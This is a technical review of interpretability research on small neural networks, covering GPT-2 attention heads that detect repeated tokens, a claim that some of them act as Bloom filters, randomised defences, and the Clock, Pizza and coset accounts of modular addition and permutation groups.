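The random codes in Gibson's network don't protect it in the same way, because they are fixed before an adversary chooses the input. Anyone with the weights can see which neurons each token uses and force a false positive by choosing input tokens that together cover all the neurons of another token.

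This would be easy in the earlier illustrative filter, which has 256 positions, 18 positions per token and 10,000 tokens. Ten random tokens cover all 18 positions of a given outside token less than once in 200,000 tries, but an attacker can choose tokens one at a time. About five tokens in the vocabulary share at least six of the outside token's positions. After the attacker picks one of them, about five tokens cover at least five of the remaining 12 positions. About five then cover at least four of the remaining seven, and about three cover the last three. Four well-chosen tokens are therefore usually enough, and the other six can be anything.

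The same weakness affects any fixed hash function, and deterministic algorithms more generally. A standard example is a cache that holds k pages of data. If there are k + 1 pages, an adversary who knows the rule for removing pages can always request the missing one. The cache must then fetch a page on every request, while a program that knew the requests in advance would fetch one on only about one request in k. Von Oswald and colleagues note that choosing at random which page to remove, from those not used recently, reduces this disadvantage from a factor of k to order log k.

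Retraining Gibson's network would change its codes, but an attacker could read the new weights too. Making the codes depend on a random seed as well as the token would be a better defence. The network fills and reads its filter in a single run, so the seed could change with every run. No one seems to have trained such a network.

A seed helps only if it is secret, because an attacker who sees it before choosing the input faces a deterministic network. Even without seeing it, an attacker can search for inputs on which the network fails for many seeds. *Faults That Fortify* (2026) describes this as a known limit of randomised defences for image classifiers, where attackers average over the randomness to recover useful gradients. The q-norm gives more weight to hard inputs that turn up in training but doesn't search for harder ones, so the recall network could have weaknesses that its tests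 missed. The colouring network was tested exhaustively, which rules out any harder cycle of the same size.

### Random seeds in language models

In *Roll the dice & look before you leap*, Nagarajan, Wu and colleagues (2025) found that networks can learn to use random input without being trained on a worst-case loss. They put a string of random characters before each training example and trained language models on ordinary next-token prediction. With new random strings, the models produced varied outputs even when they always chose the most likely next token. Longer strings gave better results.

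In one of Nagarajan and colleagues' tasks, the model learns a graph of parents and children from examples that list two siblings followed by their parent, then has to generate new, correct triplets. Picking the parent first is easiest, although the parent comes last in the output. They suggest that a random string lets the model settle on one plan in advance, whereas drawing each token at random forces it to keep track of many possible plans at once. This resembles the colouring task, in which random numbers were more useful before the vertices had finished communicating.

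They say they don't understand why the model learns to use strings that have no meaningful connection to the examples. Yao's argument rules out any gain if seeds are independent of the examples, but a finite training set may break this condition. If each example keeps the same string throughout training, a model can lower its training loss by learning which string goes with which example. Giving each example a new string every time it appears would test this explanation. Random strings didn't help diffusion models, and for the smaller of the two language models, they beat ordinary sampling on two of the four tasks only when sampling was restricted to the most likely tokens.

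Other researchers have tried to get randomness from language models through prompts. *String Seed of Thought* (2025) includes tests in which each prompt contains a different random string and an instruction to base random choices on it. *Do LLMs Know When to Flip a Coin?* (2025) used a game in which the best strategy was to choose uniformly at random. It found that some models could recognise this, but that the ability was "neither consistent nor robust".

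*Do Language Models Mix?* (2026) tests separately whether language models can choose the right probabilities and whether they can follow them. It uses a version of matching pennies, in which one player wins if the two choices match and the other wins if they differ. Without a tool for generating random numbers, the models made almost the same choice every time. Even when told which probabilities to use, they usually picked the more likely action. After observing relatively few of a model's choices, an opponent could find actions that earned more than the equilibrium payoff. With the tool, every model closely followed the probabilities it was given, but the models still didn't reliably choose the equilibrium probabilities on their own.

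## Attention heads in GPT-2 that detect repeated tokens

In a February 2026 preprint, Balogh claims that a few attention heads in each of GPT-2 small, medium and large and Pythia-160M act as Bloom filters. These heads react when the current token has already appeared in the text. Balogh treats the tokens read so far as the stored set and the current token as the query. Gibson's Bloom filter came from a toy network, and *Neural Networks learn Bloom Filters* makes no such claim about language models.

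The heads clearly detect repeated tokens, but the evidence that they do so with a Bloom filter is much weaker. That evidence comes mainly from the errors of a single head, and a simple comparison of the current token with each earlier one would explain the results at least as well.

### How Balogh tested the heads

An attention head divides a total weight of 1 among the current token and all earlier ones. Balogh's main test used 100 sentence triplets, which compare an exact repeat of a word with a synonym and an unrelated word. For each of the 144 heads in GPT-2 small, Balogh measured selectivity, which is how much more attention went to earlier copies of the current token than to other tokens. Balogh also measured how often each head missed a repeat and how it responded to synonyms.

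Heads L0H1, L0H5, L1H11 and L3H0 stood out. L0H5 is head 5 in layer 0, counting both from zero. The four heads had selectivity between 51 and 146 in the constructed sentences, and between 15 and 54 in 761 Wikipedia passages with almost 36,000 repeats. Comparison heads from the same layers averaged 0.6 on the Wikipedia passages. L3H0 missed 0.8 percent of the Wikipedia repeats, and the miss rate of the other three rounded to zero.

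Another control was an untrained GPT-2. Its starting weights are small and random, and separate matrices produce the queries and keys, so each head should spread its attention almost evenly and have no preference for repeated tokens. This control can show that training creates the behaviour, but not which method the trained heads use to detect repeats.

GPT-2 medium had 3 such heads out of 384, GPT-2 large had 27 out of 720, and Pythia-160M had 4 out of 144. Most were in early layers, and none were in late ones.

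### A curve produced by sequence length

Many methods could detect repeated tokens, so the heads' errors are better evidence of which method they use than their correct detections are. A Bloom filter's false-positive rate rises as more items are added to it. Balogh therefore gave the heads texts with more and more distinct tokens, and tested whether they mistook new tokens for repeats.

Balogh withdrew the claim that L3H0 acts as a Bloom filter after finding that the head attends to earlier text in general. L3H0 had looked like the best example. Its false-positive rate followed the Bloom filter formula with an R² of 0.99, where 1 is a perfect fit, and the fitted array had 52 to 59 bits, close to the 64 dimensions of the head's queries and keys. But the texts with more distinct tokens were also longer. When Balogh held the length fixed and varied only the number of distinct tokens, L3H0 gave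 a false positive every time.

Length alone could produce such a curve. If a head always gave the current token 20 times as much weight as each earlier token, regardless of content, the earlier tokens would together get 20 percent of the attention when there were five of them, 50 percent when there were 20, and 90 percent when there were 180. If a test counted this attention as recognition, its false-positive rate would rise and then level off, even though the head did not store or recognise any tokens.

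Balogh corrected the count for GPT-2 small from four heads to three. The counts for the other models have not been corrected in this way, so they may include heads like L3H0.

The table gives the results for GPT-2 small. The last two columns come from a separate test with similar words. A cosine similarity of 1 means that two tokens' embeddings point in the same direction.

| Head | False positives as distinct tokens increase | At cosine 0.9 | At cosine 0.4 |
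|---|---|---|---|
| L0H5 | At most 4% with up to 180 tokens | 37% | 0% |
| L0H1 | At most 4% with up to 180 tokens | 58% | 0% |
| L1H11 | 62.7% with 5, 97.3% with 20, 100% with 50 | 85% | 1% |
| L3H0 (withdrawn) | 100% throughout | 59% | 0% |

### Five bits and 0.86 hash functions

Only L1H11 still has a curve like a Bloom filter's. Balogh fitted the standard formula to it and reports an R² of 1.0, with fitted values of about 5 bits for the array and 0.86 for the number of hash functions. A Bloom filter must have a whole number of hash functions, so at least one of the fitted values can't be taken literally.

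The near-perfect fit is also weak evidence. Three of the curve's five points are saturated, with a false-positive rate at or near 100 percent, and any curve that levels off at 100 percent will fit them. With two adjustable numbers to fit the other two points, a close fit was almost guaranteed. An R² of 0.99 can also come from something else, as it did earlier for L3H0.

A simpler formula with one adjustable number fits nearly as well. If each distinct token in the text has an independent 18 percent chance of setting the head off, the false-positive rate for n distinct tokens is 1 − 0.82ⁿ, or 63 percent for five tokens and 98 percent for 20. The same formula describes a Bloom filter with one hash function and about five bits, where a new item collides with each stored item about 18 percent of the time. The curve is therefore equally consistent with a tiny one-hash filter and with a head that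 makes a separate, unreliable comparison with each token. Evidence for several hashes would be more distinctive, because a false positive could then combine bits from different members of the set, but a fitted number of hashes below one isn't evidence of this.

Even the 18 percent is hard to reconcile with Balogh's other results. In the test with similar words, L1H11 responded to only 1 percent of words at cosine 0.4. If unrelated tokens triggered it that rarely, five of them would produce a false positive about 5 percent of the time, not 62.7 percent. L3H0 shows the same discrepancy in a more extreme form, with 0 percent in the test with similar words and 100 percent in the test with many distinct tokens. The latter test probably counts some attention unrelated to mistaking one token for another.

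*The Self-Hating Attention Head* describes a GPT-2 head that attends from a word to others in its category, such as from "cat" to "dog" and "horse". A head's attention has to go somewhere, so when the text contains nothing in the category, this head attends to the marker at the beginning of the sequence. Attention to an earlier position therefore doesn't always mean that the head has found a match there.

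### A list instead of an array

L0H1 and L0H5 don't follow the formula at all. Balogh says that their false-positive rates stay low well beyond the capacity of a 64-bit Bloom filter, counting one bit for each dimension of the head, but this understates the gap. A 64-bit filter holding 180 items would do best with a single hash function, and it would still accept about 94 percent of non-members. To keep false positives at 4 percent, a Bloom filter would need about 1,200 bits, and any method that never misses a member would need more than 800.

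The heads avoid this limit because GPT-2 stores a separate key for every earlier token instead of compressing the set. Each key has 64 numbers, so after 180 tokens a head has 11,520 numbers to compare against. The stored data grows with the text, like a list. The recall network of von Oswald and colleagues, by contrast, could keep only some of the information because its attention used a memory of fixed size.

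A head in layer 0 can't form the union of codes that a Bloom filter requires. The key for an earlier token depends only on that token and its position, so the other tokens in the text can't change its score against the current query. They affect its attention weight only through the softmax, which divides a fixed total among the tokens. Three earlier tokens therefore can't each supply part of a false match, although they could in Gibson's network. This argument is weaker for L1H11, the one head with a suitable curve, because it is in layer 1, where keys can include information that layer 0 has moved between tokens.

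*Duplicate token neurons in the first layer of GPT-2* gives a simpler account of the layer 0 heads, based partly on their weights. Each head attends to tokens identical to the current one, including the current token itself. If a token at position 500 has one earlier copy at position 200, L0H5 divides its attention about equally between the two. If the token has no earlier copy, nearly all the attention stays at position 500. Balogh's data fit this account well, since L0H1 gave earlier copies an average attention of 0.49.

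This method also keeps false positives rare without any special capacity. If an exact match scores 10 points higher than any other pair, a token that has not appeared before gives each earlier token e⁻¹⁰, or about 0.00005, of the weight it gives itself. With 180 earlier tokens, about 0.8 percent of its attention goes to them in total. That share would reach 10 percent only with more than 2,000 earlier tokens, and GPT-2 can process only 1,024 tokens at a time.

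These heads still do some hashing-like compression, because each one reduces a token's 768-dimensional embedding to 64 numbers. If the reduced vectors pointed in random directions, only about one pair in 90,000 would have a cosine similarity above 1/2, and a new token would be that similar to at least one of 180 others about 0.2 percent of the time. So 64 numbers are plenty for telling tokens apart. The heads compare these short codes one by one, which is more like searching a list of fingerprints than querying a Bloom filter.

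According to the same post, L0H1's attention to earlier copies decays exponentially with distance, whereas a Bloom filter retains items regardless of when it stored them. L0H5's attention declines only a little with distance, but the head treats some common tokens, such as the comma and "and", as a group. Balogh found no misses by L0H1, but the Wikipedia passages had at most 256 tokens, which may be too few for the decay to matter.

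### False positives between similar words

Balogh also tested how similar a word must be to an earlier one to activate the heads. The test used 100 target words in short sentences such as "The chapter was noted and the chapter was confirmed". Balogh replaced the second "chapter" with words at ten levels of similarity in GPT-2's embedding space, including "sections" at cosine 0.9, "trilogy" at 0.5 and "sulfur" at 0.1. A response counted as a false positive if the head gave the target more than 0.1 of its attention.

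For all four heads, attention and false positives fell smoothly as similarity decreased. L0H5 was the most precise, with attention at cosine 0.9 only 17 percent of its level for an exact repeat. L1H11 was the least precise, with a false-positive rate that was still 17 percent at cosine 0.5. Synonyms typically had a cosine between 0.4 and 0.5, and they triggered a response 15 percent of the time in L1H11 but almost never in L0H5.

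An ordinary Bloom filter has no such pattern, because its hash functions scatter similar items as widely as any others. Balogh instead compares the heads to the distance-sensitive Bloom filter, a 2006 design by Adam Kirsch and Michael Mitzenmacher. This filter uses locality-sensitive hashing to test whether an item is close to any member of a set.

Attention would produce the same pattern without a filter. Suppose the earlier word's score is x points below that of an exact match, and the other words are too different to matter. The current token competes with the earlier word for attention, and the softmax gives the earlier word a weight of

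1/(1 + e^x)

The attention weight is 0.50 for an exact repeat, 0.27 when x is 1, 0.12 when x is 2 and 0.05 when x is 3. If x increases steadily as similarity falls, attention follows an S-shaped curve, the shape that Balogh reports and takes as a sign of locality-sensitive hashing. Heads can differ in precision just by having different scales for x. Inner products measure similarity directly, so any head that detects repeats this way should also respond to partial matches.

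Induction heads also match approximately. An induction head finds an earlier copy of the current token and predicts the token that followed it. A 2026 article in Transformer Circuits Thread, which introduces the HeadVis tool for studying attention heads, explains "fuzzy" induction as the same process applied to features instead of exact tokens. A head can then match two different words because they share features, without a hash collision.

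### What the rest of the model uses

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) had already described these heads in a study of how GPT-2 small completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the name that appears only once. The paper traces this answer to a circuit of 26 attention heads, including L0H1 and L3H0, which it calls duplicate-token heads. At the second "John", these heads attend to the first one and pass on its position. Later heads use this information to steer attention away from "John", and others then copy "Mary" to the output.

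Balogh acknowledges the overlap and ranks L0H5, L0H1 and L1H11 first, second and fourth among the duplicate-token heads of GPT-2 small. The preprint's stated contribution is to describe them as general membership filters, on the grounds that earlier work had identified them only for repeated names. But Wang and colleagues had also tested the heads on repeated sequences of random tokens, where L0H1 and L3H0 were among the three that attended most strongly to earlier copies. This result also conflicts with Balogh's ranking of L3H0 as 50th of 144. L3H0 might attend to an earlier copy when there is one and to the whole text otherwise, which would explain its false positives but not its low rank. Nobody seems to have resolved the conflict.

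The circuit also needs more information than a Bloom filter provides. A filter indicates whether an item is in the set, but not where it occurred. Wang and colleagues replaced the outputs of the duplicate-token and induction heads with outputs from other sentences. When the replacements changed the position information, the drop in the model's preference for the right name was at least 88 percent of the size of the drop from altering the later heads that use this information. When the names differed but the positions stayed the same, the effect was less than 8 percent of that size. The intervention changed both kinds of head together, so it doesn't isolate L0H1, but it suggests that the circuit relies mainly on the position of the earlier copy.

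*Duplicate token neurons in the first layer of GPT-2* found a possible use for the same information outside this circuit. One MLP neuron in layer 0 becomes more active the further back the copies of the current token are, which requires more information than whether the token has appeared before. The post doesn't establish whether later layers use this neuron's output.

Detecting a repeat also doesn't determine what the model will do. *GPT-2's IOI behavior is defined where the paper's algorithm isn't* tested sentences such as "Later, John and Mary went to Mary Park. John gave a drink to", in which both names occur twice. (IOI stands for indirect object identification, the name of the task.) The duplicate-token heads gave the earlier "Mary" 0.53 to 0.57 of their attention, compared with at most 0.001 when the park was called Cedar Park. But the model preferred the right name in 94.5 percent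 of cases, down only from 95.4. Wang and colleagues had found a much larger effect when they repeated the name in a separate sentence, such as "Mary had a good day". This raised the error rate from 0.7 to 23.4 percent. In their test, the later heads also attended to the second "Mary", whereas in the park sentences they still attended mostly to the second "John".

Balogh proposes using the heads' false positives as a warning that a model is making something up, but doesn't test the proposal. If even a correct detection can have so little effect on the output, a false one may have none.

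### Removing the heads

Balogh also removed the four original candidate heads, including L3H0, and measured the change in perplexity, which rises as the model's predictions get worse. If the heads only detected repeats, removing them should mainly affect sentences with repeated tokens.

The result depended on what replaced the heads' outputs. Replacing them with zeros raised perplexity by 14.3 percent on sentences with repeats and hardly changed it on the others. Replacing each head's output with its average raised perplexity by 9.3 percent on sentences with repeats and 13.0 percent on those without. Balogh, like Wang and colleagues, considers using the average more reliable, because later parts of the model may depend on a head's average output, which setting the output to zero also removes.

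The heads therefore matter for new tokens too. Balogh concludes that they have other roles besides detecting repeats. This would not be unusual, since *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs* (2024) estimates that at least 90 percent of the heads in GPT-2 small have several unrelated roles. But a head that matches identical tokens would affect new tokens even if it had no other role. When there is no earlier copy, it attends to the current token and adds a transformed version of that token's embedding to the residual stream. Replacing this output with an average removes information about the token, whether or not it is a repeat. L0H1 had the largest individual effect, 3.8 percent with repeats and 5.6 percent without, while removing L3H0 changed almost nothing.

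### What would settle the question

Balogh acknowledges the main limitation, writing that "our evidence is behavioral rather than mechanistic". The preprint doesn't examine the matrices that produce the heads' queries and keys. Wang and colleagues wanted to check in 2022 whether these matrices, applied to the token embeddings, give high scores to matching tokens, but they didn't have time. No independent replication or direct criticism of the Bloom filter claim seems to have appeared.

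The check should be feasible for L0H1 and L0H5, because the inputs to layer 0 are just token and position embeddings. *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons* (2025) used the weights and a single sample text to find hundreds of layer 0 neurons that respond to the wider context. One could calculate each head's score for every pair of tokens in the vocabulary. If each token's score with itself is far above its scores with other tokens, exact matching explains the low error rate, and the few high scores between different tokens should predict the false positives.

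Testing L1H11 also requires an intervention. One could find a false positive and block the head's access to the earlier tokens one at a time. If the head is falsely matching the current token to one earlier token, blocking that earlier token should remove the response. If it is attending to the text in general, its attention should move to the remaining tokens whichever one is blocked. If it works like a Bloom filter with several hashes, some false positives should disappear when any one of several tokens is blocked, because each of those tokens supplies a bit that no other token does.

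## Modular addition: one task, several claimed algorithms

Modular addition is addition that wraps around at a number called the modulus. On a clock face the modulus is 12, so 10 + 3 = 1. Small networks trained on this task are among the most closely studied in interpretability research. Almost everyone who has looked inside them has found weights and activations that rise and fall as cosines of the input numbers. Researchers still disagree about how the networks use these waves.

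### Numbers as angles

In 2022 Neel Nanda reverse-engineered a small transformer trained to add modulo 113, and in 2023 he and colleagues published a fuller analysis. The network had shown grokking, meaning that it first memorised its training examples and only much later started to get unseen ones right.

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, summarise what the analysis found. The embedding turned each number a into the cosine and sine of 2πfa/p, where p is the modulus, for a few whole-number frequencies f. Each frequency places the numbers around a circle, with a at fa/p of a full turn. The MLP neurons contained the cosine and sine of the combined angle for a + b. The logit of each possible answer c was a sum, over the frequencies, of

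cos(2πf(a + b − c)/p)

Every cosine in this sum equals 1 when c is the right answer. If p is prime, every cosine is less than 1 for any other c. Wrapping needs no separate step because a full turn leaves an angle unchanged.

The difficult step is combining the angles. The standard identity is cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y, so the network has to multiply something that depends on a by something that depends on b. A weighted sum with fixed weights can't do this, but attention can because the weights it applies to the tokens also depend on the tokens.

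### Why a few frequencies are enough

Even one frequency gives the right answer the highest score, but only by a small margin. The table shows the scores for p = 11 by distance from the right answer.

| Distance from the right answer | Frequency 1 | Frequency 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 1 or 10 | 0.84 | −0.14 | 0.70 |
| 2 or 9 | 0.42 | −0.96 | −0.54 |
| 3 or 8 | −0.14 | 0.42 | 0.27 |
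| 4 or 7 | −0.65 | 0.84 | 0.19 |
| 5 or 6 | −0.96 | −0.65 | −1.61 |

With frequency 1 alone, the right answer leads by 0.16. Frequency 3 alone is no better, since it gives 0.84 to answers 4 away from the right one. But the two frequencies give high scores to different wrong answers, so adding them raises the lead to 1.30. Doubling the scores from frequency 1 would raise it only to 0.32.

The problem is much worse for larger moduli. At p = 113 the best wrong answer scores 0.9985 on any single frequency. The network would have to multiply its scores by about 1,500 to make the right answer ten times as probable as that one.

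Combining frequencies is like combining several weak hashes, which seldom all collide for the same two items. Similarly, a wrong answer gets a high total only if it is close to the right one on nearly every circle. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, prove how many randomly chosen frequencies are enough. With m frequencies and modulus n, the right answer beats every other by more than δm, with probability at least ρ, if

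m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1)

For n = 113, four random frequencies have at least a 50 percent chance of giving a lead above 0.4, and six have at least a 90 percent chance of giving a lead above 0.6. A modulus a hundred times larger needs only about four more frequencies. The number needed grows with the logarithm of the modulus, just as the required size of a Bloom filter grows with the logarithm of the vocabulary.

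Unlike a Bloom filter, which rejects an item if any bit it checks is 0, the network adds its cosines together, so a good score on one circle can partly make up for a poor one on another. The angles of a and b also determine the angle of a + b, whereas ordinary hashes of two numbers give no information about the hash of their sum. Only the choice of frequencies is arbitrary. There are 56 possible frequencies at p = 113, and Chughtai and colleagues found that networks trained from different starting weights ended up with different ones.

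McCracken and colleagues report that networks with one hidden layer and no trained embedding learn every frequency, about n/2 of them, as earlier theoretical work had predicted. They also report that adding either a trained embedding or a second hidden layer reduces the number to a handful, but they don't know why.

### The Clock and the Pizza

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) named Nanda's method the Clock and described a second one, the Pizza. They trained two kinds of small transformer to add modulo 59, one with ordinary attention and one with fixed attention, which doesn't depend on the tokens and so can't multiply them. Both learned the task perfectly, and the embeddings in both formed circles.

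The Pizza averages the two points instead of adding their angles. On a clock face, 10 is at 300 degrees and 3 is at 90. The Clock adds these to get 390 degrees, the same direction as 30, which is 1 o'clock. The midpoint lies inside the circle in the direction of 15 degrees, and doubling this also gives 30. For 6 + 7, which has the same answer, the midpoint is at 195 degrees, opposite the first midpoint, but doubling that gives 390, or 30 again. All the midpoints for one answer therefore lie on a line through the centre, and each answer corresponds to a pair of opposite slices of the circle.

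If w = 2πf/p, the midpoint is

cos(w(a − b)/2) × (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2))

To double the angle, the network needs only absolute values. The difference |cos t| − |sin t| is always within about 0.17 of cos 2t, and two ReLU neurons give an absolute value because |z| = ReLU(z) + ReLU(−z). Zhong and colleagues present this as the simplest version, and the trained circuit they examined used a more complicated combination. The resulting score for answer c is approximately

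|cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The second factor is the Clock's score. The first, the midpoint's distance from the centre, is the Pizza's weakness. On a clock face, 1 is opposite 7 and 2 is opposite 8, so both pairs have their midpoint at the centre, and the midpoint can't distinguish their sums, 8 and 10. With an odd modulus, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but at p = 59 the worst pairs have a midpoint only 0.027 from the centre.

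Using several circles helps because a pair that is nearly opposite on one circle usually isn't on another. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle of the fixed-attention network's embedding, accuracy fell to 32.8 percent, compared with 91.4 percent when they kept three. Each of the three had a partner with twice the frequency, on which numbers nearly opposite on the original circle almost coincide. Keeping all six circles restored perfect accuracy. The network with ordinary attention needed only three.

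### Telling them apart

Zhong and colleagues proposed two measures to classify a trained network automatically.

Gradient symmetricity is the cosine similarity between a logit's gradients with respect to the two embeddings, averaged over many inputs and outputs. The Pizza uses only the sum of the embeddings, so changing either one has the same effect and the measure is close to 1. In the Clock, the effect of changing one embedding depends on the other, so the two gradients generally differ. The fixed-attention network scored 0.99 and the ordinary one 0.33.

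Distance irrelevance is the standard deviation of the correct answer's logit among pairs with the same difference a − b, averaged over all differences and divided by the logit's standard deviation over all pairs. It is low for the Pizza algorithm because the logit depends mostly on the difference, so it varies little among such pairs. Distance irrelevance was 0.17 for the fixed-attention network and 0.85 for the ordinary one.

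The logits gave more direct evidence for the Pizza algorithm. When Zhong and colleagues isolated single circles in the fixed-attention network, the Pizza formula explained about 99 percent of the variance in all its logits and the Clock formula about 75 percent.

Zhong and colleagues then trained many networks with widths from 32 to 512 and attention rates from 0 (fixed attention) to 1 (ordinary attention). At a width of 128, the networks switched sharply from the Pizza to the Clock as the attention rate rose. Wider networks switched at a higher attention rate. Zhong and colleagues suggest that extra width makes the linear layers more capable but helps attention less, because its weights are still single numbers. Some networks learned neither method. Their embeddings formed lines or more complicated curves instead of circles, particularly in deeper networks. These cases were left for later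 study.

### From angles to matrices

Modular addition is an example of a group, a set of elements with a rule for combining any two and a way to undo each one. Another is S₅, the 120 ways to rearrange five objects. Combining two rearrangements means doing one and then the other, and the order can change the result.

Chughtai and colleagues proposed a single algorithm for all finite groups. It uses representations, which assign a matrix ρ(a) to each element a so that ρ(a)ρ(b) = ρ(ab). The proposed network looks up ρ(a) and ρ(b) and multiplies them to get ρ(ab). It then scores each answer c by the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of ρ(ab)ρ(c⁻¹), where c⁻¹ is the inverse of c. The trace is highest when c = ab. In modular addition, the matrices are rotations of the plane and the trace is 2cos(2πf(a + b − c)/p), the score Nanda had found.

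Chughtai and colleagues tested this on a network with one hidden layer trained on S₅. Two representations explained 84.8 percent of the variance in its logits. One is the sign, which is +1 or −1 depending on whether a rearrangement takes an even or odd number of swaps. The other is the standard representation, which uses 4 × 4 matrices. Keeping only the part of the logits that these two explained reduced the test loss by 70 percent. The embedding matrices could have had rank 120, but their rank was 17, exactly enough for the sixteen entries of a 4 × 4 matrix and one sign. They also reported extracting ρ(ab) from the neurons' activations.

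### The coset account

In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment with the same architecture and reached a different conclusion. They found no evidence that the network multiplied matrices, except for the sign, where the matrices are single numbers. They argued that it instead sorted rearrangements into sets called cosets.

A subgroup is a smaller group within a group, such as the rearrangements that leave object 1 in place. That subgroup's cosets divide the 120 rearrangements into five sets of 24, according to where object 1 ends up.

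Suppose two neurons test whether two rearrangements, done one after the other, move object 1 to place 5. This happens when the first moves object 1 to the place from which the second moves an object to place 5. One neuron gives the five places the values 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4, then subtracts the value for the first rearrangement's place from the value for the second's. The difference is 0 exactly when the places match, but ReLU also turns negative differences into 0, so the other neuron uses the same values with the signs reversed. If both neurons are silent, object 1 ends up in place 5. Twenty-five such tests, one for each combination of object and place, are enough to identify any rearrangement. Silent neurons also marked the right answer in the hand-coded fact networks of Linsefors and Bushnaq.

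The logits alone can't show which of the two accounts is right. The trace of the standard representation for abc⁻¹ equals the number of objects that ab and c send to the same place, minus 1. This trace is 4 for the right answer and 2 for an answer that differs from it by a single swap. A network that counts shared cosets therefore produces the logits that the matrix account predicts, without multiplying any matrices. Stander and colleagues prove a more general version of this link.

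So the case for cosets depends on the neurons. Stander and colleagues trained 128 networks on S₅ and 100 on S₆, the group of permutations of six objects. They checked whether each neuron's input was nearly constant within the cosets of any subgroup, of which S₅ has 156. For more than 99 percent of the neurons, the input varied less within the cosets of some subgroup than it did overall, and for most it barely varied within them. Removing the neurons that failed this test left the accuracy unchanged in 126 of the 128 S₅ networks.

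They also intervened on the S₅ networks. Reversing the sign of the contributions from both rearrangements left accuracy at 100 percent, while reversing only one reduced it to 0. This fits a mechanism in which the two contributions must cancel. The most distinctive test replaced ReLU with the absolute value, so that a single neuron could detect every mismatch. Accuracy stayed at 100 percent and the loss fell, although the networks had never trained with that function. The matrix account doesn't predict this improvement.

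### An attempt to combine the two

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found a structure that connects the accounts. For each representation it used, the network had learned a small set of vectors that the representation's matrices only rearrange. For the standard representation of S₅, these can be five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions, one for each object that S₅ permutes. Measuring how far each vector extends in a fixed direction gives five values that add up to zero, like 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4 in the coset example. The cosets therefore describe what the neuron tests, using values that come from the geometry of the representation.

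Wu and colleagues also proposed a stricter way to evaluate such explanations. They turned theirs into a program that reads a network's weights and calculates a guaranteed minimum accuracy. Trying all 14,400 pairs would give the exact accuracy without understanding the network, so an explanation is useful here only if it makes the calculation faster. Their program ran three times as fast as trying every pair, and guaranteed at least 95 percent accuracy for 45 percent of the S₅ networks. They couldn't get a useful guarantee from the explanations in the two earlier studies alone. For the remaining 55 percent of networks, either the new explanation is incomplete or the calculated minimum is lower than the explanation justifies.

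*Grokking as a Subspace Search* (2026) uses the S₅ setup of Stander and colleagues, with 40 percent of the pairs for training and 8,640 for testing, and adds related tasks such as computing aba⁻¹. Computing aba⁻¹ would be a good test of the coset account, because a determines both which object b has to move and where b has to move it, so comparing one value from a with one from b is no longer enough.

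### An approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem

McCracken and colleagues extended the coset account to modular addition. They argue that the networks studied by Nanda, Zhong and their colleagues all carry out an approximate version of the Chinese Remainder Theorem.

By the exact Chinese remainder theorem, if a modulus is a product of numbers that share no factors with each other, the remainders for those numbers determine the remainder for the whole modulus. For example, 91 is 7 × 13, and 10 is the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. One can therefore add modulo 91 by adding modulo 7 and modulo 13 separately and combining the results.

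A neuron that responds to a wave can compute a remainder. With a modulus of 66 and a frequency of 11, adding 6 to a number moves it exactly one turn around the circle. The neuron responds identically to numbers 6 apart, so its response depends only on the remainder after division by 6. With a modulus of 67, adding 6 gives 66/67 of a turn. Numbers 6 apart are now only close together on the circle, so the neuron's responses to them are similar but not equal. McCracken and colleagues call a set of numbers linked by a few such steps an approximate coset. In the table for p = 11, frequency 3 gave a high score to answers 4 away for the same reason, since adding 4 gives 12/11 of a turn.

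The proposed algorithm picks random frequencies, and the number it picks grows with log n. The neurons for each frequency narrow the answer down to an approximate coset, and the output layer adds up the evidence from all the frequencies.

The experiments covered networks with one to four layers, with and without attention, using prime and composite moduli. In the first layer, nearly every neuron's input was close to the sum of a cosine of a and a cosine of b with the same frequency. Across a wide range of training settings, replacing neurons with fitted waves did not lower the network's accuracy. The number of frequencies grew logarithmically with the modulus. In networks trained modulo 66, frequencies that give exact cosets appeared more often than other frequencies.

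The results support the general picture of many partial clues that agree only on the right answer, but they are weaker evidence for the Chinese Remainder Theorem in particular. Almost any method that combines independent weak codes, including a set of random hashes, should also produce logarithmic growth. The theorem also can't split a prime modulus. McCracken and colleagues first expected networks with composite moduli to learn the exact theorem. However, they often found only one frequency that divided the modulus, among others that didn't, and neurons with either kind of frequency behaved alike, so they proposed an approximate version of the theorem.

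The account is also deliberately abstract. McCracken and colleagues compare it to breadth-first search, which is the same algorithm whichever data structure stores the list of places to visit. In this sense, the Clock and the Pizza are two implementations of one method. This view may be right, but it doesn't establish which implementation a given network uses. Their wider conjecture, that networks trained on any group learn exact or approximate cosets, is based on modular addition and on the permutation results of Stander and colleagues. McCracken and colleagues haven't tested the groups between these two cases.

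### Whether the Clock exists

In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, a later study with several of the same authors, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) argued that the Clock and the Pizza are not two different algorithms and that the Clock does not arise naturally in training.

They start from the first-layer neurons, whose input is

cos(2πfa/n + φ) + cos(2πfb/n + φ′)

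The phases φ and φ′ determine where each wave peaks. If φ = φ′ in every neuron with a given frequency, those neurons together receive only two independent numbers, the coordinates of the sum of the two embeddings. The sums for all input pairs fill a disc, as in the Pizza. If the two phases vary independently, the neurons receive all four coordinates of the two embeddings. Across all input pairs, these coordinates form a torus, the surface of a ring. The Clock would need a circle at this stage, which neither case produces.

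Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues then examined the phases in hundreds of trained networks. Networks with fixed attention and networks with ordinary attention had almost the same distribution of phases, with φ and φ′ usually close together. They also examined one frequency in each of the Pizza and Clock networks that Zhong and colleagues had published. In both, two dimensions explained more than 99 percent of the variation in the neurons' inputs, and the points formed a disc. In networks that received the two embeddings side by side instead of added together, the points formed a torus.

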